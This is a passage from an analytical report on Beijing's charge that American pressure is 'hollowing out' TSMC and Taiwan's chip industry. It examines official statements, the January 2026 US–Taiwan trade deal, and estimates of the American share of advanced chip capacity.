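On 3 March 2025 Wei, by then also TSMC's chairman, appeared with Trump at the White House to announce that the company would invest a further $100 billion in the United States, as Focus Taiwan's *Trump, TSMC announce US$100 billion in new investment in U.S* (2025) reported. The money would pay for three more chip factories, two advanced packaging plants and a research centre. The announcement brought TSMC's planned American investment to $165 billion.

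China Daily responded with a long article, *Hollowing out of TSMC not beneficial for Taiwan* (Zhang and Shi, 2025), in a series that it described as countering DPP disinformation. Zhang and Shi called the investment a "protection fee" that the DPP was trying to pay Washington. The TAO's spokesperson does not use that phrase in the article. The nearest source is Ma Ying-jeou, a former president of Taiwan, whom they quote asking whether the government thought selling TSMC as "protection money" would let it go on advocating independence.

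Chen himself complained in the article that the plan benefited American industry rather than Taiwan's, and that the DPP was "selling out Taiwan" for American help with separation from China. He was also answering Raymond Greene, Washington's unofficial envoy in Taipei, who had said that American policy made Taiwan "stronger, safer and more prosperous" and that the United States and Taiwan could build supply chains for drones and robotics without China. Chen asked whether pressing TSMC for $100 billion strengthened Taiwan or merely made "America great again".

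At the TAO's briefing on 26 March, a reporter asked about the investment, a US request for more, and fears that TSMC would leave Taiwan completely. Global Times' *Taiwan affairs office responds to TSMC's US investment push* (2025) reports that Chen called TSMC "a fat piece of meat on the chopping block". He said the DPP was content to see it become "USMC", and that Taiwan's people would lose jobs and future opportunities. He also called President Lai a "professional Taiwan-seller".

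Trump then imposed a 32 percent tariff on Taiwan, which made Zhu's argument easier. On 16 April she said that the DPP had sold out the island's core industries and got high tariffs in return, according to Xinhua's *Mainland blasts DPP authorities for 'selling out' Taiwan's interests to US* (2025). She contrasted this with Beijing's retaliation against American tariffs, which she said people in Taiwan admired. New reports of a joint venture between TSMC and Intel had also appeared. Zhu was asked about fears that the United States was "hollowing out" Taiwan's chip industry, a phrase she did not use in her answer. She said that the fears were "not groundless" and that Lai would hand the industry over before long, according to Global Times' *It is only a matter of time* (2025).

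The statements continued through the autumn. On 5 November, when a reporter asked about Trump's prediction that the United States would control half the chip market within two years, spokesperson Zhang Han again accused the DPP of ignoring industry and the public for the sake of independence (summarized in GMT8 Press, *The Taiwan Affairs Office of the State Council*, 2025).

On 10 December Chen answered two questions about TSMC at one briefing. One was about an interview in which Lai had supported the company's expansion in the United States, Japan and Europe as a contribution to global prosperity. Chen called the expansion the "outflow and depletion" of Taiwan's most valuable industrial assets, which Xinhua rephrased as "hollowing out" in its headline, *DPP authorities slammed for hollowing out Taiwan's industrial strengths* (2025). The other was about the US commerce secretary's statement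 that Washington wanted more than $300 billion of investment from Taiwan in the tariff negotiations, along with help training American chip workers. The reporter said the ultimate goal was to move the island's entire chip supply chain. According to the translation in Taiwan Security Monitor's *Taiwan Affairs Office*, Chen replied that Lai's government had "knelt before even negotiating" and let the United States take whatever it wanted.

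### Plunder, sale and loss

"Hollowing out" covers three accusations: that Washington is plundering Taiwan's chip industry, that the DPP is selling it, and that Taiwan's people will be poorer and less safe as a result. Chinese spokespeople usually combine them, but each needs different evidence and may be true without the others.

There is decent evidence that Washington pressed TSMC. The experts who rejected the 2022 rumour said the company had gone to Arizona because the US government asked it to. By 2025 Trump was threatening chip tariffs of up to 100 percent, and Washington suggested that the new investment might spare TSMC from them. But "plunder" is the wrong word for factories that TSMC owns and American subsidies help pay for. The word might fit better if Washington also obtained the company's most advanced research, which is why the research centre worried critics more than another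 factory would have. Zou Zhiqiang, of a US-based group that campaigns for unification, told China Daily that TSMC was gradually moving high-end research to America and that the intention was to take the company away.

The accusation that the DPP is selling TSMC is harder to support. The TAO says the DPP is doing this in return for American backing for independence, yet by April 2025 Zhu was saying that it had received a tariff instead. If so, Taipei either made a very bad deal or gave way under threat. In his answer of 10 December, Chen said that Lai's government was "voluntarily giving up TSMC" and, shortly afterwards, that TSMC "was forced to announce" its extra $100 billion. These statements could both be true if Washington forced the company while Taipei stood aside, but that would make the DPP guilty of weakness rather than treason.

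How much Taiwan's people lose depends largely on what TSMC keeps in Taiwan. Keegan and Churchman (2023), in *Tensions Intensify as Taiwan-US IT Cooperation Blossoms*, thought the fears of December 2022 unfounded because two very large factories in Taiwan were about to start making 3-nanometre chips, three years before the smaller Arizona plant, and TSMC was already building a 2-nanometre factory in Hsinchu. That was a good argument when TSMC planned to spend $40 billion in Arizona, but it is less certain to hold for the later $165 billion plan or the trade agreement that followed in January 2026.

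Only the plunder accusation matters much to the AI dialogue, because it is the only one about American motives. Yet from 2024 to 2025 the TAO talked mostly about the DPP. Chen objected to Washington's attempt to separate Taiwan's industry from the mainland's, and Zhu called Taiwan a pawn. But no spokesperson said in these reported answers that the United States was moving TSMC to contain China, a claim the two newspapers had made in 2022.

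### The same worry inside Taiwan

TSMC's short name in Chinese is 台積電, where the first character stands for Taiwan. Taiwanese critics of the Arizona investment replace that character with the one for America to make 美積電, "American TSMC". The terms "USMC", "USSMC" and "American Semiconductor Manufacturing Company" in the Chinese statements are presumably attempts to translate the same joke into English.

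The joke is popular with the Kuomintang (KMT), Taiwan's main opposition party, which favours closer relations with the mainland. In March 2025 Ma, a KMT member, called the new investment a major security crisis. His question about protection money contained almost all of the TAO's accusation that the DPP was selling TSMC in pursuit of independence. The worry extended beyond the KMT. China Daily cited a February survey by a Taiwanese foundation in which more than 80 percent of respondents opposed transferring TSMC's advanced technology to the United States. In the same survey, 62.5 percent agreed that the chip industry was a "silicon shield" that would bring America and other Western countries to Taiwan's defence, a belief that gives people a reason to want the factories kept in Taiwan.

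It is hard to tell whether Chinese critics took the hollowing-out charge from Taiwanese critics or the reverse. Doublethink Lab found Chinese accounts spreading it in 2022, and Taiwan's legislators were discussing it by the elections. Zhu and Chen then cited Taiwanese opinion as evidence. But Burn Lin would have known that chips cost more to make in America regardless of any Chinese social media campaign.

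At a press conference two days after the White House announcement, the DPP spokesperson Han Ying replied that TSMC had been building factories abroad since 2001, in Singapore, Nanjing, Kumamoto and Dresden, and that the KMT's predictions of an American, Japanese or German TSMC had never come true (DPP, 2025). Han Ying then applied the word "sell" to Ma's own record. In 2015, when Ma was president, the chairman of the Chinese chip group Tsinghua Unigroup had boasted of buying TSMC and, separately, of a merger with MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer. According to the DPP, Ma told Nikkei, which had asked him about Chinese takeovers, that Taiwan should trust China.

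Han Ying's colleague Wu Cheng said that the real danger was theft. Taiwan's investigators had uncovered at least 51 cases of Chinese economic espionage between 2022 and 2024, including illegal recruitment of senior chip engineers and shell companies set up to obtain technology. Wu also recalled a Taiwanese researcher's 2016 warning that the island's chip industry might disappear by 2025 unless it accepted Chinese investment, but the industry still existed in 2025.

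In a memo the same day, the DPP answered each charge. It said Taiwan's chip industry had grown in research, technology and output while TSMC expanded abroad. It denied that the investment was a hedge against invasion, arguing that a war over Taiwan would do far more damage to the world economy than moving some factories could prevent. It said the investment would serve TSMC's main market and fit the "non-red supply chain", its term for production that avoids China.

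The record of TSMC's earlier factories is a fair but limited point against the KMT, because Nanjing makes older chips and none of the other sites had received anything like $165 billion. The reply that an invasion would be ruinous is weaker still, because it gives TSMC and its American customers no reason not to insure against one.

The DPP was also inconsistent about who had made the decision. At the press conference, Han Ying called overseas expansion TSMC's own strategic choice. The memo, answering a different complaint, said the government had a key role, both as a major shareholder and as the reviewer of large foreign investments. Claiming credit for that role makes it harder to deny responsibility for the outcome, and the TAO's accusation of selling is plausible only if the government was responsible.

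### Destroying TSMC, or seizing it

Some of the rumours went further and said that America would blow up TSMC. This idea came from an American journal article, *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021), published by the US Army War College. It asked how to deter China from invading Taiwan without threatening a war between great powers. McKinney and Harris thought it was becoming harder to deter China by persuading it that an invasion would fail, because China could probably overrun the island even if the United States intervened. A Chinese analyst with navy connections told them that China aimed to take Taiwan in 14 hours and expected the Americans and Japanese to need 24 to respond.

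They preferred to persuade Beijing that it might win the island and still regret it. CFR, the American think tank, quotes their proposal for a "targeted scorched-earth strategy", which Taiwan and its allies could pursue most effectively by threatening to destroy TSMC's factories. They also wanted Washington to make the status quo more tolerable for Beijing, so that it would lose less by waiting. Their article therefore proposed a way to avoid war, though few who later quoted it mentioned this.

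Critics thought the threat to destroy TSMC's factories was unnecessary. Chen Ming-tong, the head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, said that even if China got hold of the hen, it would not be able to lay golden eggs, meaning that China could not run the factories if it captured them. Others doubted that economic damage would deter Beijing, since any plan to invade would already have allowed for it.

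On 30 May 2022, six months after the article, Chen Wenling, chief economist of the China Center for International Economic Exchanges, told a forum at Renmin University that China must recover Taiwan if the West imposed sanctions on China as destructive as those on Russia. "We must seize TSMC", she added, according to Taipei Times' *Chinese action on TSMC advocated by economist*. Her centre operates under China's top economic planning agency, so she has some standing, but she is not a government spokesperson.

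Her condition was odd, because the sanctions on Russia had followed its invasion of Ukraine, and it is not clear what would bring similar sanctions on China before it had attacked anyone. Chinascope's *China's Government Scholar* translated parts of the speech, in which she told China to prepare for American "strategic containment and suppression" and to slow its opponents' efforts to cut supply chains. She said that TSMC was speeding up a transfer to the United States, with six factories planned, and that China must not let it achieve all its goals. TSMC had announced only one factory there at the time. She connected containment with TSMC's move several months before the October controls, and she saw China as the loser.

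American politicians soon took up the proposal to destroy the factories. Army Technology's *US Won't Let China Take Taiwan Chip Makers* reported that Robert O'Brien, Trump's former national security adviser, said in November 2022 that he did not think the United States would ever let China take the factories intact. In March 2023, he said in Semafor's *The U.S. would destroy Taiwan's chip plants if China invades* (2023) that America and its allies would "never" let them fall into Chinese hands, and compared the choice to Britain's decision to destroy the French fleet after France surrendered to Nazi Germany. He did not say that a plan existed. FTV News' *Ex-Trump adviser says only China, not the US, poses threat to Taiwan* (2023) reported that later that month, while visiting Taiwan, he distanced himself from the remarks.

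At a panel in California in May 2023, Seth Moulton, a Democratic congressman, said one idea for deterrence was to tell the Chinese that "if you invade Taiwan, we're gonna blow up TSMC". He added that this was not necessarily the best strategy and that the Taiwanese disliked it. Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon policy chief, called it a terrible idea that would cost the world economy $2 trillion in the first year. Moulton said twice that he was not promoting it, but also that American policymakers were actively debating such things (Taipei Times, 2023).

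A Chinese television station then posted a clip on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The clip kept his first qualification but cut his statement that he was not promoting the idea. According to FTV News, it was titled "Bomb TSMC to contain the mainland". Peterson and Eakin (2023) found in *China-Taiwan Weekly Update, May 12, 2023* that media close to the KMT presented the story the same way Chinese state media did. Taiwan's defence minister had to say that the armed forces would not tolerate an attack on the island's facilities.

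### Relocation as preparation for abandonment

Chinese commentators linked the factories in Arizona to the talk of demolition in Taiwan, sometimes in different ways. A video from September 2022 said the US treasury secretary had confirmed that Washington had decided to destroy TSMC because it could not get what it wanted from the company. The FactCheck Center found that she had not said this and traced the idea to *Broken Nest*. The video had about 35,000 views and a machine-read script.

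Global Times' *US 'chip war' puts Taiwan's semiconductor sector in tough position* (2023) offered a more careful version after O'Brien's interview. It conceded that the talk of destruction might be exaggerated, but argued that it was really meant to frighten Taiwanese companies into moving to America. It also claimed that some American politicians would rather destroy everything if the companies refused to go.

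On 7 March 2023, Qin Gang, China's foreign minister at the time, asked why the United States "secretly formulates a so-called plan to destroy Taiwan" while talking about peace. SCMP's *China's 'two sessions' 2023* (2023) noted that he gave no details, but that an American radio host had made a similar claim the month before, which Taiwan's foreign ministry called unverified and false. Qin did not mention TSMC, but in the same press conference he told Washington to stop using Taiwan to contain China.

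The TAO applied the idea directly to TSMC in January 2025, after Trump nominated Elbridge Colby to run Pentagon policy. Colby had written in 2023 that it would be "insane" to let the company fall into China's hands intact, DatacenterDynamics reported. Chen Binhua said that some Americans saw TSMC as meat on a chopping block, and that "if they can't have it, they'll destroy it", according to Global Times' *TSMC 'a piece of meat on the chopping block'* (2025). He concluded that relying on America brought Taiwan harm.

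Beijing had better grounds for this than for the video. Colby was about to hold a powerful office, and nobody had cut his words out of context. There is also some logic in inferring from the Arizona factories that America would abandon Taiwan. Flournoy objected to blowing up TSMC because of the cost to the world economy, and every advanced chip made in Arizona reduces America's share of that cost. The same chips would also reduce the economic harm to America if it stayed out of a war. Zou made this point to China Daily, saying that with the industry in America, Washington need not worry much about a crisis in Taiwan.

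But the possible effects of relocation do not show what Washington intends by it. None of the Americans quoted proposed moving the factories first and destroying the rest later. *Broken Nest* depended on Taiwan's factories staying valuable, since a threat to destroy something that has already moved would deter nobody. According to Robbins, American officials told Bloomberg in 2022 that destroying TSMC was not under consideration. The proposals show that people near power discussed demolition, but not that Arizona was part of a plan for it.

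### An industry that Beijing is trying to do without

Beijing's complaint about losing TSMC is in tension with its own policy. Xi wants China to be self-sufficient in technology, and he gave his economic chief, Liu He, the job of helping Chinese chipmakers overcome American sanctions. If they succeed, the mainland will no longer need TSMC. A China Daily editorial in December 2022 lamented that Washington was hollowing out Taiwan's edge in chips, then promised that China would strive harder for self-reliance. It did not mention that a successful Chinese industry would erode the same edge. Xin Qiang, who directs the Taiwan Studies Center at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Global Times in December 2024 that moving production to America would harm Taiwan and might speed up the mainland's efforts to make its own chips.

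China needs TSMC for ordinary chips until its own factories catch up, and Taiwan still sells these to the mainland in large quantities. China relies on TSMC less for advanced AI chips, because American rules already stop TSMC from making many of them for Chinese customers, wherever the factory is. Moving production back from Phoenix to Hsinchu would not give Chinese AI companies more of those chips.

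A government can also want an asset while building a substitute in case it never gets the original. Chen Wenling plainly saw TSMC this way, and the chairman of Tsinghua Unigroup presumably did too. If Beijing expects to govern Taiwan one day, every engineer and machine that leaves for Arizona is a future loss to China. The phrase "our Taiwan region" in the Global Times editorial implies this.

This explains why Beijing might mind the move, but not why the TAO keeps warning that the US will abandon Taiwan. If chips are part of America's reason for defending Taiwan, making them in Arizona weakens that reason, which should please Beijing. Beijing would have little reason to give this warning unless the warning itself was useful. Its most likely purpose is to persuade Taiwanese voters that the DPP has given away the island's best industry for a promise that Washington won't keep.

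The TAO recommends closer integration with the mainland as the remedy. In December 2024 Zhu followed the remark about a used-up pawn with praise for Taiwanese companies that had grown through cross-strait cooperation. According to Taiwan Security Monitor, Zhang Han dismissed the "non-red supply chain" in 2026 as "handing over Taiwan's industries to others" and again offered integration instead. The TAO objects to Taiwan depending on the United States but would be happy for Taiwan's industry to depend on China, despite Chen's talk of economic independence.

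## The January 2026 US–Taiwan trade agreement and a test of the hollowing-out charge

Until 2026, the TAO's complaint about TSMC concerned the company's plans and an American president's demands. In January 2026, Taipei itself agreed to the expansion, in a deal that exchanged investment in American chip plants for lower tariffs. The deal's specific terms and sums make the hollowing-out charge easier to test.

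### What the two sides signed

Washington and Taipei have no diplomatic relations, so two unofficial bodies that do the work of embassies signed for them: the American Institute in Taiwan and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office. They signed a memorandum on investment on 15 January and a trade agreement on 12 February. Washington did not release the text of the memorandum at the time, according to Thompson Hine's *U.S. and Taiwan Sign Agreement on Trade* (2026), a law firm's summary. Its terms come from a fact sheet, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership Through an Agreement on Trade & Investment*:

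- Taiwanese companies will invest at least $250 billion in American production of chips, energy and AI.
- Taiwan will provide at least $250 billion in credit guarantees for further investment, mainly to bring over the rest of the chip supply chain.
- The two sides will set up industrial parks in the United States.
- The "reciprocal" tariff, which Trump had imposed on most trading partners in 2025, will be no more than 15 percent for Taiwanese goods.
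- Taiwanese chipmakers that build in America can import a quota of chips free of Section 232 duties, which are tariffs a president may impose on national security grounds.

The reciprocal tariff had been 20 percent. Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun, who led the talks for Taipei, said the memorandum set no deadline for the $250 billion and left the timing to the companies, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan commits to investing US$250 billion in U.S. chip sector* (2026). It was also unclear whether the sum included the $165 billion TSMC had already promised, which would make up about two-thirds of it.

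The credit guarantees cover less than the full $250 billion. Cheng said the government would guarantee 50 to 60 percent of the loans with a leverage multiple of 15 to 20, and would therefore need a fund of only $6.25 billion to $10 billion, Taiwan Today reported. These figures are consistent if $250 billion is the total value of the loans. Half of that is $125 billion, and a twentieth of $125 billion is $6.25 billion. The state would then guarantee $125 billion to $150 billion of lending, and the banks would carry the rest of the risk.

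The 15 percent rate includes the normal tariff, as Cheng had announced in January, so a product with a normal tariff of 5 percent would be taxed at 15 percent in total rather than 20. The February agreement confirmed these terms. According to the US Trade Representative's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, Taiwan agreed in return to remove or reduce 99 percent of its tariff barriers and planned to make purchases including $44.4 billion of American gas and oil by 2029. On chips, the fact sheet refers to the January memorandum and adds that Taiwan's preferential treatment takes into account its "economic and national security alignment" with the United States. Chinese officials looking for evidence that Washington mixes trade with strategy could quote that phrase.

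Eight days later the US Supreme Court ruled that Trump had exceeded his authority in imposing the reciprocal tariffs. Washington replaced them with a temporary global tariff. The rate actually charged was 10 percent, according to Taiwan's central bank (2026), while Taipei had negotiated a rate of 15 percent. Cheng said the ruling did not affect the Section 232 terms, the Taiwanese broadcaster TVBS reported. But it disrupted the government's plan to send the agreement and the memorandum to the legislature together, according to Focus Taiwan. By April the agreement had stalled (Chuang, in *Supreme Court ruling stalls Taiwan-US trade deal, zero-tariff car imports in limbo*). Its remaining benefit to Taipei was mostly protection from chip tariffs that Washington had threatened but not yet settled.

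### Where 40 percent might come from

US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the goal was to bring 40 percent of Taiwan's entire chip supply chain and production to the United States. Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, replied that he did not know how Lutnick had made his calculations, according to Asia Business Daily's *40% of Semiconductor Production to Move to U.S*. Kung's ministry expected the United States to have 15 percent of the two countries' combined capacity for 5-nanometre and newer chips in 2030, and 20 percent in 2036.

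The number may come from the import quota. While a Taiwanese company is building an American plant, it can import 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity without paying Section 232 duties. Once the plant is finished, the allowance falls to 1.5 times. Suppose the plant will make 100 wafers a day. During construction, the company can import 250 a day duty-free. Afterwards it can import 150 and make 100 at the plant, so its duty-free supply is still 250, of which 40 percent is made in America.

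If Lutnick's figure came from there, it is a share of what Taiwanese companies sell in America, a much smaller target than 40 percent of everything Taiwan makes. He had used a similar measure before, when Taipei Times reported in December 2025 that he wanted the United States to make 40 to 50 percent of the chips it consumes. But in September 2026 he again told CNBC that Taiwan "will bring 40% of their chip production to America". Trade officials in Taipei did not respond when asked whether they had agreed to this (Chen and Chi, in *Lutnick: Taiwan To Bring 40% of Semiconductor Production to US*).

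The quota also gives the hollowing-out charge some support that the TAO has not used. If American demand stayed flat, each finished plant's output would replace an equal quantity of duty-free imports from Taiwan. If demand grows, Taiwan's exports can grow too, though the extra chips may face a tariff. Cheng said in January that the final rates and quotas were not yet settled.

### Plunder or extension

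On 14 January, the day before the two sides signed the deal, a reporter asked about a New York Times story that TSMC would build at least five more plants in Arizona. The TAO's Zhu Fenglian called the expected agreement "economic plunder" that used high tariffs as leverage, and a scheme to "bleed" Taiwan's industries, according to Taiwan Security Monitor. A week later, Peng Qing'en alleged three American motives, only one of them about China. He called Taiwan a pawn for containing China, an ATM for American manufacturing, and a "cash cow" for the American military-industrial complex.

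Zhu was right about the leverage. On 16 January Lutnick warned that chipmakers that did not invest in America could face a 100 percent tariff. But he aimed the threat at South Korea as well as Taiwan (Financial News' *Lutnick warns of 100% tariffs on semiconductors if no U.S. investment* (2026)). Taiwan's 15 percent rate was also the same as the rate for South Korea, Japan and the European Union. Washington was using tariffs to pull factories away from its friends in general, which looks more like ordinary, if heavy-handed, industrial policy than a plan aimed at Taiwan.

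Peng's other argument was about cost. Besides the figures on labour and margins, he cited reports that depreciation on equipment at TSMC's American plants was as much as four times higher than in Taiwan. TSMC has said it expects its overseas plants to take 2 to 3 percentage points off its gross margin at first and 3 to 4 points later. It can afford this, since its company-wide gross margin was 67.7 percent in the second quarter of 2026. High costs in America also weaken Peng's conclusion, because they give TSMC a reason to keep as much production in Taiwan as its customers and Washington will allow.

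Cheng answered that the deal was "not an industrial relocation, but instead an extension and expansion" of Taiwan's technology industry. She added that the government supported companies in keeping their roots in Taiwan and investing more there, according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Denies US Deal Harms Economy as TSMC Builds Abroad* (2026). She pointed out that output at home had grown while companies expanded abroad. Focus Taiwan's reporter objected that TSMC had only recently begun investing abroad and that its American and Japanese plants still brought in little of its revenue. Growth at home so far is therefore weak evidence about what will happen once the large American plants are running.

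Cheng did not say whether the deal would make America less likely to defend Taiwan. The usual fear is that it would, but Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, worries about the opposite, that TSMC's investment may work like "a large bribe" and give Americans a new economic interest in protecting the island. He considers this a danger because he opposes going to war over Taiwan's chip plants.

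### From another $100 billion to a plant in Texas

TSMC has promised far more investment in the US than Taipei has approved. When the TAO called the company's investment a "token of allegiance" on 8 July, Global Times added that Taipei had just approved money for TSMC's American subsidiary for the sixth time, bringing the total to $44 billion. On 16 July TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, announced another $100 billion for Arizona, which raised the company's promised investment to $265 billion, about six times the amount Taipei had approved.

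Wei gave few details in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). The money would pay for several factories making 2-nanometre and newer chips and for advanced packaging plants, "probably" four or more in all. TSMC had no firm schedule because the pace would depend on the market and customers.

He attributed the investment to demand from American customers and thanked the American authorities for their support. The US Commerce Department's *Semiconductors* presented it as a result of the January deal. Both accounts may be true. Demand for AI chips explains why TSMC needs more plants, and tariffs help explain why it is putting some of them in a country where they cost more. The trend is also older than the deal. The United States was already the largest destination for Taiwanese investment abroad in 2023 and 2024, according to Taiwan's central bank.

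On 22 July a reporter asked the TAO about fears that TSMC's new US investment would turn it into "American TSMC" and hollow out the chip industry. Spokesperson Zhang Han replied that the DPP was "hollowing out the foundations of Taiwan's economy" for political gain, and that this would harm people's livelihoods as well as the industry's future (钛媒体's *台积电将在美国亚利桑那州加码投资1000亿美元，国台办：受害的不仅是产业未来*). Zhang thus adopted the "hollowing out" phrase, which Zhu had not repeated when answering a similar question in April 2025.

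Two weeks later, *U.S. pressure threatens Taiwan's chip industry* (2026), a short item built around a cartoon on the People's Daily website, ended with nearly the same sentence about the industry's future and people's livelihoods, so it is better read as repeating Zhang's view than as a second opinion. It added Trump's forecast that 40 to 60 percent of semiconductor production would be in the United States by the end of his term, but didn't specify whose production he meant. The item itself claimed that Taiwan's industry "risks losing its foundation", which is milder than Zhang's claim.

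TSMC then began looking beyond Arizona, and by October it was considering a campus in Texas where each factory would cost at least $20 billion, according to *TSMC eyes a multibillion-dollar Texas campus for more AI chips* (Stan, 2026). Taiwan was also raising $4 billion to build a Texas industrial park for the small manufacturers that supply companies such as TSMC (Tom's Hardware, *Taiwan raising $4 billion to build industrial park in Texas*). The park deserves more attention from the TAO than it has received, because an industry can lose one factory without much harm but would find it harder to replace a cluster of suppliers.

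In late November, a filing for local tax breaks described a $22.6 billion TSMC project in Brazos County, Texas. The plant would make 2-nanometre or more advanced chips from 2031, and TSMC would buy most of the equipment in 2030 (Downing, 2026, *TSMC's $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn't make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031*). TSMC had not made a final decision (HardverFokusz.hu, 2026, *22,6 milliárd dolláros gyárat tervez a TSMC Texasban*), and Arizona remained the alternative (Mencinger, 2026, *TSMC considers Texas for new $22B plant as Arizona waits in wings*).

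The TAO took a question about the Texas plant on 2 December. Zhu replied that if outsiders kept draining blood from Taiwan's strongest industries, the transfer of high-end chip capacity would be an inevitable step in hollowing out its chip industry. She said the DPP was content to be a piece in America's game of "using Taiwan to contain China" and an "ATM" for the return of American manufacturing, the state broadcaster CCTV reported.

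Zhu's two images, the game piece and the ATM, are the ones Peng had used in January, so they were probably standard wording by the end of 2026. They also mark a change from 2024 and 2025, when the TAO's reported answers about TSMC did not connect its American plants with containing China. But the connection is loose, because a game piece and an ATM serve different purposes and Zhu did not explain how a factory in Texas would hold China back.

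She could have found better support in Taipei. A month earlier, Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, had written in Foreign Affairs that the United States was competing with China for dominance in superintelligence and needed Taiwan to win. Voice of America (2026) reported that the State Department responded by praising Taiwan and welcoming TSMC's extra $100 billion, which it said supported American leadership in technologies critical to national security. Lin was publicly and willingly offering Taiwan as a partner against China, which is different from Taiwan being used as a pawn, although officials in Beijing may not care much about the difference.

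### Where the newest chips are made

TSMC names its processes after 2 nanometres in angstroms (tenths of a nanometre), so A16 is roughly a 1.6-nanometre process and A14 is its successor. The table combines the schedules TSMC gave investors in January and July with reports from TVBS, Focus Taiwan, HardverFokusz.hu and Downing on individual sites.

| Process | Taiwan | United States |
|---|---|---|
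| 5 and 4 nm | In volume production; TSMC is converting some 5 nm equipment to 3 nm | First Arizona factory, since late 2024 |
| 3 nm | In volume production; new lines due in the first half of 2027 | Second Arizona factory, due in the second half of 2027 |
| 2 nm and A16 | 2 nm since late 2025, in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung; A16 due in the second half of 2026 | Third Arizona factory, under construction; Texas from 2031, if TSMC builds there |
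| A14 | Due in 2028, presumably in Taiwan first | Possibly in the plants promised in July, which have no firm schedule |

Taiwan makes each generation of chips well before Arizona does. It began making 3-nanometre chips around the end of 2022, nearly five years before Arizona will. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said in January that Taiwan would keep the most advanced technology because a new process has to become stable there before the company can transfer it, which takes at least a year. Taipei can also use the law to keep Taiwan ahead, since it reviews TSMC's large foreign investments, but the delay would probably exist anyway. TSMC's process engineers are mostly in Taiwan, as are 87 percent of its employees and over 90 percent of its capacity, according to SemiAnalysis' *TSMC Overseas Fabs*.

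But a one-year minimum is much shorter than the present gap. TSMC is already bringing forward its Arizona schedule, and Taiwan could stay ahead in every generation while its lead shrank from five years to one or two.

TSMC's spending does not suggest that it is leaving Taiwan. The company raised its 2026 investment budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion. The $265 billion promised to America equals a little over four years of spending at that rate, and TSMC will spread it over a longer period. In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that most of the new capacity was going into Taiwan, where the company could build more easily. The 13 plants it plans there include chip factories and packaging plants. In July the county government of Chiayi, in southern Taiwan, announced two more TSMC facilities at an advanced packaging site (Qin and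 Yang, *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan*).

Taiwan's share of the world's advanced chipmaking capacity is nevertheless falling. It was 68 percent for 16-nanometre and newer chips in 2023, and Evertiq, a trade news site, reported a forecast of 60 percent for 2027. TrendForce expects the United States to have about 28 percent of the world's advanced capacity by 2030, according to SemiMedia, although that includes Intel's and Samsung's American plants.

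Analysts cited in TrendForce's *TSMC's Kumamoto 3nm Upgrade Highlights Overseas Output Reportedly Hitting 20% by 2028* (2026) expected TSMC's overseas plants to make about a fifth of its output by 2028, including older chips. These forecasts go out of date quickly. In March 2025, TrendForce forecast that the United States would account for only 6 percent of TSMC's output by 2035 (SemiMedia's *TSMC expands US investment, Taiwan to retain over 80% capacity by 2030* (2025)), and TSMC has since promised another $100 billion.

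### An estimate of the American share

The forecast that Arizona will eventually have about 30 percent of TSMC's capacity for 2-nanometre and newer chips comes from the company itself. Jeff Su, its head of investor relations, repeated this in January, but Wei did not give a date when an analyst asked for one. The forecast and Kung's figure of 20 percent are compatible, because Kung's ministry also counts 5- and 3-nanometre chips, which TSMC makes mostly in Taiwan. Both figures are older than the July pledge. A rough calculation can bring them up to date, on these assumptions:

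1. Every chip factory has the same capacity.
2. Of the six chip factories planned in Arizona before July, the first two make 4- and 3-nanometre chips and the other four make 2-nanometre or newer ones. Those four are TSMC's 30 percent.
3. Kung's 20 percent for 2036 describes the same six factories, all finished.
4. The July pledge adds three chip factories, and the rest of the "four or more" plants are for packaging.
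5. TSMC builds everything it has announced, closes nothing and converts no older lines to 2 nanometres. Japan does not count.

If four factories are 30 percent of the capacity for 2-nanometre and newer chips, the total is 4 ÷ 0.30, or about 13.3 factories, of which 9.3 are in Taiwan. If six factories are 20 percent of the capacity for 5-nanometre and newer chips, the total is 6 ÷ 0.20, or 30 factories. Adding three American factories raises the share for 2-nanometre and newer chips to 7 ÷ 16.3, about 43 percent, and the share for 5-nanometre and newer chips to 9 ÷ 33, about 27 percent.

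The result depends heavily on what Taiwan builds in the meantime. Its 13 planned plants may already be counted in the 9.3 factories, or some may be additional.

| Scenario | US share, 2 nm and newer | US share, 5 nm and newer |
|---|---|---|
| Plans before July 2026 | 30% | 20% |
| Three more factories in Arizona, none in Taiwan | 43% | 27% |
| Three more in Arizona, four more in Taiwan | 34% | 24% |
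| Three more in Arizona and one in Texas, none in Taiwan | 46% | 29% |

The weakest assumption is that all factories produce the same amount. TSMC's largest sites in Taiwan may well produce more than a typical American factory, which would make the American shares too high. But the July pledge might include four chip factories instead of three, which would give the same result as the Texas scenario. Kung thought that making 3-nanometre chips in Kumamoto, Japan, would add only one or two percentage points to the overseas share.

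On these figures, Lutnick's 40 percent is within reach for the very newest chips if Taiwan builds nothing beyond its January plans. It is far off for 5-nanometre and newer chips as a group. To reach 40 percent of those, TSMC would need ten more American factories than it had planned before July, with no further growth in Taiwan. At $20 billion each, they would cost at least $200 billion. Trump's forecast of 40 to 60 percent by the end of his term in January 2029 is not credible for TSMC, because the Texas plant would not open until two years after that and the July plants have no dates.

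### A smaller share of a larger industry

The hollowing-out charge is true if it means that Taiwan will make a smaller share of the newest chips. TSMC's own forecast implies that Taiwan's share of the company's 2-nanometre production will fall from 100 percent to about 70 percent, and after the July pledge it could fall below 60. Taipei's word "extension" is accurate about the factories but omits this loss of share. The loss gives people who believe in the silicon shield reason to worry.

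The hollowing-out charge is false if it means that Taiwan's chip industry is already empty or is emptying now. Taiwan can make more chips even as its share falls, provided total output grows enough. In the second scenario, its share of 5-nanometre and newer chips falls to about 73 percent. Even if that share had started at 100 percent, Taiwan would make as many chips as before once total output had grown by 37 percent. TSMC's revenue grew by almost 36 percent in 2025, and the company expected growth of slightly more than 40 percent in 2026. Higher prices explain some of that growth, but Taiwan is clearly adding capacity.

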